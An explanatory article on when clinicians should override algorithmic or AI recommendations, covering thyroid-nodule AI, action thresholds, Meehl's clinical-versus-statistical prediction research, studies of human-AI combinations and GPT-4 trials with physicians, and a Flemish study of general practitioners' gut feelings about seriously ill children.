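# When clinicians should override algorithmic recommendations: tacit judgement, intuition and regret in medicine

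## What it means to override an algorithm in medicine

Software now estimates risk, reads scans and proposes diagnoses and treatments in many parts of medicine, but a clinician usually makes the final decision about the patient's care. An override is a clinician's decision to depart from an algorithm's recommendation, either by acting when it recommends against action or by holding back when it recommends action. The algorithm may be a points score added up on paper or a neural network that reads images. An override can protect a patient from an algorithm's mistake or reject good advice, and an observer may not be able to tell which has happened.

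*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) starts with a routine clinic visit. An endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

Accepting the flag may lead to care the patient does not need. *Preliminary analysis of AI-based thyroid nodule evaluation in a non-subspecialist endocrinology setting* reports that ultrasound studies of whole populations find thyroid nodules in as many as 60% of people, and only a small percentage are malignant. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* describes how following up every suspicion leads to repeat scans, needle biopsies, unclear laboratory results and sometimes avoidable surgery. A clinician who rejects the flag must document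 the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, even when the nodule is harmless. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the clinician may be liable for the delay, which is part of why Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to making doctors the failsafe for AI.

The track record of thyroid software does not establish in advance whether a clinician should override it. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, a 2025 trial, a commercial tool averaged 71.3% accuracy in telling benign from malignant nodules. Participants, who ranged from students to experienced ultrasound users, gave the right biopsy advice 69.8% of the time before seeing its output and 69.3% afterwards.

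### Four grounds for an override

The endocrinologist may have unrecorded information, which a clinician can see, hear or ask about but the algorithm never receives. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, built a model of heart-attack risk in emergency patients and listed what it lacked, including how patients looked, what they said, and their X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Colino (2024), in *Does trusting your doctor's gut feeling lead to better care?*, adds posture and facial expression. In the thyroid clinic, the doctor may have tilted the probe and seen the nodule from an angle missing from the image that the tool scored.

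Clinicians also recognise patterns that they have learned from earlier patients and cannot fully describe. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His first example was riding a bicycle, which people do well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. He argued that we attend to a whole, such as a face, while relying on details that stay in the background. We recognise a friend at a glance, even though most verbal descriptions of the friend's face would fit millions of people. Polanyi thought diagnosis worked the same way, and that the lists of symptoms students learn from a textbook are useless until they have practised applying them at the bedside. He thought the details could be partly analysed, since motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up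 a skill. So a doctor who cannot explain a judgement may still be right, and an algorithm trained on enough images may have picked up some of the same cues.

Radiology offers a way to measure this. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to score each one for abnormality. The study reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The median reader reached about 0.81 for visible cancers and about 0.56, only slightly better than chance, for images with no visible sign of cancer from women who developed it later. In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, radiologists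 could tell abnormal images from normal ones after a glimpse but could not say where the abnormality was. The skill seems to come from training, since radiologists outperformed untrained viewers in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021).

A half-second impression may add nothing to a machine's assessment if the machine already has the same information. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to combine the impressions of 53 radiologists with the score of a deep-learning tool of the time. On 80 cases, the tool alone had an AUC of 0.79, the averaged impressions 0.76 and the combination 0.88. That gain came from pooling all 53 radiologists' impressions. Used individually, the impressions of 34 of the 53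 improved the tool's performance, and the average gain was about 3%. Because the model combined the impressions with the tool's score and never replaced one with the other, the result supports using a hunch as an input more than using it to override the tool.

Evidence from the bedside is often anecdotal. Colino reports the case of an 80-year-old man with a gallstone stuck in his bile duct, normal vital signs and stable blood tests. Keith Siau, a British gastroenterologist, wanted to wait a day for a blood thinner to wear off. The senior colleague treating the man reluctantly agreed, but Siau then realised that he had dismissed the colleague's sense that something was wrong. He rang back, asked whether the man would deteriorate, and brought the procedure forward. By the time the patient arrived, he had a fever and a heart rate of 180 to 200. The earlier vital signs and blood tests would have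 given a score little basis for predicting this. But people retell the hunches that prove right, and one such case cannot show how often hunches are right.

A clinician can also accept the algorithm's estimate but reject its recommendation because they or the patient weigh the harms differently. Two doctors may agree that a nodule has a 10% chance of being cancer but disagree about whether to do a needle biopsy. Anticipated regret, the regret a person expects to feel if the choice turns out wrong, can change such a decision.

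The last ground for overriding a tool is knowing that it is faulty or is being used outside its range. The clearance summary for Koios DS, an AI tool for reading ultrasound, rules out its use on sites of earlier surgery and on images with Doppler or other overlays (reproduced by Innolitics). A worrying score from a surgical scar would therefore deserve little weight. Thyroid tools can also behave differently on different makers' ultrasound machines, so *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* calls for local checks before full deployment.

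Unrecorded information, learned pattern recognition and a faulty tool all give a clinician reason to think the estimate is wrong for this patient, and outcomes can in principle show whether the clinician was right. A clinician who weighs the harms differently can accept the estimate but reject the recommended action, because the weighing changes how likely cancer must be before a biopsy is worth doing. Counting how many patients turn out to have cancer cannot show that this weighing is wrong.

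### What a flag is worth

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 thyroid nodules, 50 of them cancerous. The counts are invented.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the nodule | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Tool clears the nodule | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool correctly flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly clears, here 760 of 950, or 80%. The chance that a flagged nodule is cancer is lower than both, at 45 in 235, or about 19%. Benign nodules are so much more common than cancers that a 20% error rate among them produces 190 of the 235 flags.

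The likelihood ratio of a finding is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of disease. A flag appears in 90% of cancers and 20% of benign nodules, so its likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5. The odds of cancer before the scan are 50 to 950, about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.5 gives 0.237, which is the same 19% expressed as odds. A clear result has a likelihood ratio of 10/80, or 0.125, so it divides the odds by eight.

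A clinician's observation also has a likelihood ratio. If the look of a simple cyst is a tenth as common among cancers as among benign nodules, seeing it multiplies the odds of cancer after a flag by 0.1, from 0.237 to about 0.024, a probability of just over 2%. This multiplication is valid only if the observation is independent of the information the tool has already used. If the tool has already taken the cystic look into account, multiplying again counts the same evidence twice and makes the clinician too confident.

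Published accuracy figures also depend on who decided the correct answers. *Assessing agreement with a single-center expert consensus* reports that a thyroid AI had 100% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity at its stricter threshold, but these figures measure agreement with expert ultrasound readers, not with tissue diagnoses. An endocrinologist who disagrees with such a tool is disagreeing with other experts' readings, which could be wrong.

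### The action threshold

A clinician who knows the probability of disease must still decide whether to treat. In 1975, Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed treating if the probability exceeds a threshold and withholding treatment if it falls below. Among other uses, they recommended the method for working out how much "soft" clinical data should affect a decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the method to two thresholds, one above which to test and a higher one above which to treat without testing.

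The single threshold follows from two quantities. Let B be the benefit of acting on a sick patient, compared with leaving that patient alone, and let H be the harm of acting on a healthy one. If the probability of disease is p, acting does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

and solving for p gives the action threshold:

Pt = H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same expression as 1/(1 + B/H). If the benefit of a prompt biopsy for a patient with cancer is 19 times the harm of a needless one, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

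Djulbegovic and colleagues also show that the threshold depends on the patient's values. Suppose a treatment spares a sick patient 10 units of illness and causes 1 unit of side effects in anyone who takes it. B is then 9, H is 1 and the threshold is 10%. For a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, B is 8, H is 2 and the threshold is 20%. Nobody can know an individual's benefit and harm in advance, so the figures have to come from trials in groups of patients. The formula also requires that doctors can define the disease separately from the outcomes they want to prevent. They can do this for cancer confirmed under the microscope, but it is harder for a recurrent blood clot, which both defines the disease and is the event that treatment should prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a separate threshold for such cases.

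Whether a set of overrides is beneficial depends on the share of patients with the disease among those whose recommendation the clinician rejected. Overriding towards action is beneficial if that share exceeds the threshold, Pt, and overriding towards inaction is beneficial if it is below Pt.

An override can first take the form of inaction, such as not doing a recommended biopsy. The 5% threshold for biopsy treats the benefit of biopsying one cancer as 19 times the harm of one unnecessary biopsy. If a clinician dismisses 200 flagged nodules and 4 of them (2%) are cancer, biopsying all 200 would have brought 4 × 19 = 76 units of benefit and 196 of harm, so the overrides prevented a net 120 units of harm. If 16 (8%) are cancer, the biopsies would have brought 304 units of benefit and 184 of harm, so the overrides lost a net 120 units of benefit. The clinician was then right about 184 of the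 200 patients but still did more harm than good. The clinician also has to choose well which nodules to dismiss, because 19% of the flagged nodules in the table are cancer and dismissing 200 at random would miss about 38 cancers.

Suppose a score recommends against further tests for a group of patients with chest pain, but doctors override it and test them anyway. If a test does 24 units of good for a patient with a blocked artery and one unit of harm to a patient without one, testing does more good than harm when over 4% of the patients have a blockage. If the doctors test 250 patients and find 15 blockages (6%), the benefit is 15 × 24 = 360 units and the harm is 235, a net gain of 125, although 94% of the tests found nothing. With 5 blockages (2%), the same decision would have led to a net loss of 125 units.

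Medical decisions can be worthwhile on average even when a large share of them are not. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that heart-attack testing at one hospital cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which seems reasonable. But when they sorted the tests by predicted risk, they found that 62% cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

### Why hospitals rarely see the answer

When doctors override an algorithm, it is hard to measure what share of those patients have the disease, because the decision itself affects which outcomes anyone sees. If a doctor orders a test against the algorithm's advice, the hospital can count the results. If the doctor overrides the algorithm to treat the patient, the treatment may prevent the event that would have revealed the disease. If the doctor decides against a biopsy, there is no tissue to examine, so a missed cancer may be discovered years later,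 at another hospital, or never.

Records can make this worse when they count untested patients as negative. If a hospital used such records to audit its 200 skipped biopsies, it would find no cancers among them, however many there were, and every override would look correct. Chang and Wiens (2024), who study this kind of data in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that models trained on such labels could amplify the bias.

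Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits, in which doctors tested 2.9% of patients for a blocked artery. The doctors never saw the model's risk predictions, so these were disagreements rather than overrides, but they raise the same difficulty, because doctors may have information the model lacks. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the group with the highest predicted risk. Taken at face value, the predictions implied 2,738 missed positives among the high-risk untested patients, in a sample where testing had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought that implausible, and ECGs showed that the doctors had made good use of information the model lacked. Where tracings were available, adding them to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

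To check whether doctors were right to leave patients untested, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to those patients over the next 30 days, counting deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients and 15.6% in the highest-risk group. Under common clinical rules, doctors should consider a test at 2%. Apart from deaths, this method misses what happened to patients who went to a different hospital system, and some high-risk patients may have been too frail for treatment. However, the researchers excluded patients with recorded signs of frailty, and many of the rest had not even had an ECG, which suggests that nobody suspected a heart problem.

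The most direct evidence came from comparing patients who arrived on different shifts. Staff on some shifts tested more readily than others, and which staff a patient saw depended largely on when the patient arrived. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no statistically significant difference to health. But among patients with high predicted risk, mortality over the following year was 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts, a reduction of 32%.

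## The broken-leg case and the long contest between clinicians and formulas

Psychologists began arguing about when to overrule a formula long before hospitals had AI. The best-known example comes from Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with simple statistics. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. In the version told in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so nobody would stand by the 84% prediction.

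A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that a formula does not include and that makes its prediction wrong for one person. Meehl granted that such a fact should overrule even the strongest statistics. He did not accept that these facts are too rare to matter, because a wrong prediction still matters to the patient concerned. There are also many such facts, so a clinic that sees each one only once in several years may still regularly see patients to whom one applies.

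Clinicians often object that they treat individuals, while statistics describe groups, and the broken-leg example bears on this complaint. Any probability belongs to a group of similar people, which statisticians call a reference class, and each new fact moves a person into a narrower group. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl himself. Mortality tables give the chance that a white man of 75 will die within a year. A heart valve scarred by rheumatic fever raises that chance, a daily five-mile walk lowers it, and a thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is correct for the group it comes from. Narrower groups fit the individual better, but they soon contain too few people to give a reliable figure, since ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups. At some point the clinician has to guess. The broken leg is unusual because we can tell without counting cases that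 someone in a hip cast is unlikely to go to the cinema.

### Why Meehl distrusted most exceptions

Overriding the equation is safe in the cinema case because anyone can be almost certain that the person has a cast and that it restricts their movements. A medical equivalent would be a score that gives a high risk of appendicitis to a patient whose appendix was removed years ago. The operation note records the removal, and a patient without an appendix cannot get appendicitis.

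Most reasons for overriding a score are weaker on both counts. A doctor may feel that a man with chest pain is too relaxed to be having a heart attack. A colleague might not find him relaxed, and perhaps nobody has counted how often relaxed patients turn out to have a blocked artery. Grove and Meehl were thinking mainly of parole boards, psychotherapists and admissions committees, who predict behaviour. Medicine deals with more physical facts, such as the missing appendix, so it may well offer more genuine broken-leg cases than psychology does.

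Grove and Meehl also used arithmetic to argue that clinicians see broken legs too often. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the prediction is yes or no, one of them is right in each of those cases. A clinician who is less accurate overall must therefore be wrong in most of the disagreements. The table shows this with invented counts for 1,000 patients.

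| | Patients | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 800 | 640 | 640 |
| They disagree because the clinician weighed the same facts differently | 160 | 50 | 110 |
| They disagree because the clinician saw a broken-leg cue | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 760 |

The clinician is right about 72% of patients and the formula about 76%. Across the 200 disagreements, the clinician is right only 80 times.

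The table also shows a complication that Grove and Meehl raised against their own argument. Many disagreements with the formula arise because the clinician weighs the same facts differently, and inconsistently from one day to the next. These can hide a smaller number of good overrides, which start with the clinician noticing something special. In the table, a clinician who accepted the formula except in the 40 broken-leg cases would be right 780 times, more often than either the formula or unrestricted judgement. A clinician who gave up only the broken-leg overrides and kept reweighing everything else would be right 700 times.

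They advised following the formula in general and setting a high threshold for departing from it. They called this a very important research question and knew of no study that had addressed it. The argument also treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas the action threshold weighs a missed disease against a needless test.

### The record from 1928 to 2000

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the parole records of 3,000 offenders in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and previous offences, favoured each man. Two prison psychiatrists were right somewhat more often than this tally when they predicted success on parole (85% and 80%, against 76%), but less often when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, while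 the tally covered everyone.

In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and compared its predictions with those psychiatric staff made at a conference before treatment.

| Outcome of treatment | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 31 |
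| Improvement | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Over all 343 patients, that comes to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Yet many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, some highly interpretive. The staff could evidently notice useful things about their patients, but they did much worse at combining these observations into a forecast.

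By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more so, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He cautioned that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and that only five reported results for individual clinicians. He thought a few clinicians might consistently beat the equation, but that it would take repeated testing to tell them from the lucky ones.

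Grove's later meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, was much larger, with 617 comparisons from 136 studies of health or human behaviour. Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. The full report, which Grove and colleagues published in 2000, gives nearly the same figures, at 63, 65 and 8. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favoured them had nothing obvious in common.

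Clinicians and formulas tied in almost half of the studies, and Grove and Meehl count those ties in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. That reasoning is less persuasive when a doctor will examine the patient anyway. A doctor and a formula that are equally accurate may also make different mistakes, and even a less accurate doctor can add information to a score, as a later case about bleeding patients shows.

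### What happened when clinicians could adjust the formula

Most of these studies compared unaided clinicians with a formula. In an override, by contrast, the clinician knows the recommendation and decides to depart from it. Meehl's book describes one study in which the people making predictions knew the formula's prediction, although it concerned university students. Melton asked 14 counsellors to predict the first-year grades of 543 students after interviewing each for about an hour. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the result was of borderline statistical significance. But counsellors who predicted poorly by themselves did as well as the good ones once they could consult the formula's table.

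*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to identify patients with progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same data, inexperienced clinicians were right 63% of the time and experienced ones 58%. When the clinicians also saw the rule's output, the figures rose to 68% and 75% respectively. The experienced clinicians improved more, but both groups would have done better by accepting the rule's answer every time.

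That is a fair test of how well clinicians and formulas combine the same facts, but it can't show much about broken-leg cues, because the clinicians worked from test results without seeing the patients.

### Why discretion loses accuracy

Much of the loss comes from inconsistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that approximated the weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that, on new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. Each equation contained only the clinician's own weighting of the scales, but it was more accurate because it applied that weighting the same way every time, whereas people shown the same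 case twice often reach different conclusions.

Poor feedback, such as a missing outcome after a skipped biopsy, keeps clinicians from correcting their mistakes. Worse, some feedback reinforces mistakes. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the people he had picked out, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

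Clinicians also treat rare cues as if they were common. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a genuine broken-leg cue. A clinician spots all ten but wrongly sees one in another 90 patients, and reverses the formula's yes-or-no prediction for all 100. If the formula was right about 72 of those 90, the clinician has corrected 28 predictions and spoiled 72. Colleagues will hear only about the ten clear successes. Grove and Meehl quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that people "mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

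Feeling certain is little protection against error. As a young man, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt strongly that he knew how each one would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. He called this the illusion of validity.

### Where expert intuition can be trusted

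Gary Klein, by contrast, had studied fire commanders, who often recognise a good course of action at once without comparing options. He and Kahneman expected to disagree when they wrote together, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation matches a familiar pattern, and the expert recalls the answer from memory, even if they cannot name the cue.

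It follows that the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, whether or not anyone can list them. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Detecting infection early in newborn babies comes close to meeting both conditions. Klein's colleague Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. By going through particular cases with them in detail, the researchers identified a set of cues. Some were missing from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. In a later study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training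 programme. Infection produces physical signs, these nurses saw many sick babies, and the tests or the baby's condition soon showed whether they had been right.

Predicting whether a psychiatric patient will attempt suicide in the coming years is much harder to learn. Attempts are uncommon and depend partly on events that have not happened yet, and treatment may prevent the outcome that would have tested the prediction. The psychiatrist may also have lost touch with the patient by the time an attempt occurs. Suicide attempts were among the outcomes that formulas predicted much better than clinicians in the 2000 meta-analysis. Formulas are still often wrong in tasks like this, but they are wrong less often than clinicians because they consistently apply weak cues that people miss.

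In a single day, a clinician may do some tasks where their intuition is reliable and others where it isn't, and feel equally sure each time. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal in professional life, with medicine among their examples. When a clinician's hunch conflicts with an algorithm, it is more useful to ask how many times they have made that particular judgement, and how quickly they learned whether they were right, than how confident or senior they are.

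They also argued that building an algorithm requires a well-chosen list of variables, a measurable outcome and many similar cases, and that changing conditions can make it obsolete. They therefore both wanted people to keep supervising algorithms, but warned that supervisors grow passive when a machine is in charge. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence gives reason to reject it.

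Kahneman and Klein doubted that the older studies showed clinicians missing any highly reliable cue, because people with enough practice and quick feedback usually find such cues themselves. The heart-attack research by Mullainathan and Obermeyer is compatible with that view, even though their model found high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested. The model found them by combining many recorded details, a task where consistency helps.

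### The same pattern with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) extended the comparison to AI. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the tasks went well beyond medicine.

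Vaccaro and colleagues reported the results as Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but the combination did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. Decades earlier, Leli and Filskov's clinicians had also improved with the rule's help but still did worse than the rule alone.

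The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these figures largely reflect how well people choose when to override it.

The split is easy to see in one of the pooled studies because the AI's accuracy and the kind of participants were the same across its different tasks.

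| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The difference between the first and last columns gives the net effect of the overrides. Participants' overrides reduced the number of correct answers by four per 100 hotel reviews and increased it by 17 per 100 bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with Kahneman and Klein, since someone with enough practice and feedback to learn a task has also had the chance to learn where they go wrong.

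Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the AI's output and showing them its confidence, did not significantly change the results. Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it does better, looked more promising, but only three of the experiments tested it and their combined gain was not statistically significant. Results also varied widely between experiments, and much of that variation remains unexplained, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular clinic.

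Chatbots made the question more pressing for doctors. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with their usual reference sources alone or with the language model GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though GPT-4 alone, with prompts that the researchers wrote, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

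A successor trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, and GPT-4 helped physicians more with these than it had with diagnosis. Among 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. So physicians can accept a model's advice and benefit from it, but in this trial, too, they did not clearly improve on the model's own performance.

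GPT-4 dates from 2023, so both trials are out of date as measures of what AI can do. If the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, a doctor's discretion should do more harm on tasks of this kind as models improve, because the AI alone will outperform the doctor on more of them. But an override may depend on noticing something nobody mentioned, such as a cast, and a doctor can't do that with a written case because the writer has already chosen which facts to include.

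## A general practitioner's gut feeling about a sick child

A family doctor examining a feverish child can notice things that nobody has written down, but it is still difficult to judge whether the illness is serious. Young children see doctors often, nearly always with infections that clear up on their own, and a serious infection may at first look like a minor one. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, put the share with a serious illness at about 1 in 200. They cite a British audit in which, at first contact, doctors missed half of the children with meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection.

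Their own study covered 3,890 children in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and tested whether a doctor's unease adds information beyond the clinical examination. The doctors used no algorithm. Their explicit assessment took the place of a score, and their gut feeling was a possible reason to depart from it.

### Two judgements about the same child

In 2004, general practitioners (GPs) and community paediatricians recorded the symptoms and signs of children aged up to 16 who had been ill for no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, they also recorded two judgements. "Clinical impression" meant that the illness seemed serious based on the history, observation and examination. "Gut feeling" meant an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Doctors could record their gut feeling as yes, no or unsure,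 and the main analysis counted "unsure" as yes.

A child counted as having a serious infection if a hospital admitted them for at least 24 hours with an infection on a set list. A panel that did not know the doctors' answers decided both clear and doubtful cases. Twenty-one children met the definition, including 12 with pneumonia and six with a kidney infection.

Doctors had a gut feeling about 120 of the 3,890 children, and 13 of those 120 had a serious infection. But some of the 120 already looked seriously ill, and a doctor does not need intuition to worry about them. The 3,369 children whose illness the doctors judged not to be serious are a harder test of intuition. Six of them had a serious infection.

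| Children judged not seriously ill | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

General practitioners had a gut feeling about two of the six infected children (33%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%), a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Of the 46 children who prompted the feeling, two were infected, so a gut feeling raised the risk of infection from about 0.2% to about 4%.

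The absence of a gut feeling changed the risk much less. Among children who prompted no gut feeling, the risk was still 0.12%, and four of the six infections were in this group. So the result supports doing more when a doctor feels alarm despite a reassuring assessment, but it gives a doctor who feels no alarm little reason to dismiss a warning from another source.

### What a 4% risk justifies

Acting on all 46 gut feelings would have meant responding to two children with serious infections and 44 without. That is worthwhile if the benefit to a child with a serious infection is more than 22 times the harm to a child without one. A 4% chance of serious infection is therefore high enough to justify some responses but not others.

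A 4% risk should easily justify seeing the child again the next morning, which takes the family an hour or two and may bring forward treatment for pneumonia by a day. Asking a colleague to look at the child is even less of a burden. Admission is harder to justify because it can involve blood tests, nights away from home and unnecessary antibiotics. If early admission helped an infected child ten times as much as it harmed an uninfected one, the threshold for admitting would be 1/11, or about 9%, which is well above 4%. Doctors might also refer the child to a hospital for assessment without admission, and the harm of that depends partly on the distance and the wait.

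The size of the benefit is uncertain. Van den Bruel and colleagues counted an infection only if it led to admission, so all six children eventually reached hospital. Acting on the feeling could have got two of them there sooner, but the researchers did not measure how much that would have helped.

They recommended that a gut feeling always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for and when to return. The doctor could get that advice by referring the child. But they warned that if inexperienced doctors referred every child who gave them a gut feeling, many families would make unnecessary trips to emergency departments.

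Doctors in the study did not always act on their unease. At the first contact, they did not refer nine of the 21 children with serious infections, including four about whom they had recorded a gut feeling. One was a three-year-old who had been ill for five hours and was irritable, inconsolable and crying differently from usual. The doctor suspected a virus, but the child had pneumonia.

### What set off the feeling

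Van den Bruel and colleagues looked for features associated with a gut feeling when the doctor's explicit impression was reassuring. If parents said the illness was different from earlier ones, the odds that the doctor had a gut feeling were about 36 times as high, after adjusting for the other recorded features. A history of convulsions had an even larger estimated effect, but so few children had one that the 95% confidence interval ran from about 4 to over 1,000.

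The child's appearance had smaller effects. In an analysis that left out examination findings, drowsiness, not laughing and a change in breathing each multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by three to five. Weight loss and urinary symptoms also made a gut feeling more likely.

The instructions to doctors may have strengthened the link between gut feeling and parents' concern. The researchers had said that a gut feeling might come from the parents' behaviour, such as a mother seeming more anxious than at previous visits, so some doctors may have recorded a gut feeling because a parent was worried. The parent's worry would still be useful information, since parents know how the child normally behaves, but a hospital could learn of it by asking them directly.

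Staff at an Australian health service ask parents and carers "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate, according to team members writing in MJA InSight+ (2025). HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports that parents and carers expressed concern in 4.7% of 189,708 answers. According to the study's summary, quoted in HIFA's *Caregiver concern for clinical deterioration in children* (2025), concern remained strongly associated with intensive care and mechanical ventilation after the researchers allowed for abnormal vital signs. Once staff record the answer, an algorithm can use it too.

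In Flanders, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could come from cues that doctors noticed but could not name, differences between doctors in how readily they worry, and chance. The study cannot separate these, so it does not show that the unexplained part contains anything useful.

Doctors also seemed to overlook some relevant signs. A high temperature did not make a gut feeling more likely, although Van den Bruel and colleagues note that about one in 20 children in primary care with a temperature of 40°C or more has a serious infection. Diarrhoea made a gut feeling less likely. Doctors may have found it reassuring because it is common in mild illness, but it can also be an early symptom of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

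### Experience made the feeling rarer

The odds that a doctor had a gut feeling fell by about 5% for each year since graduation, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. At that rate, the odds after 20 years would be a little over a third of their original level. When senior doctors did have a gut feeling, it was about as accurate as a junior colleague's.

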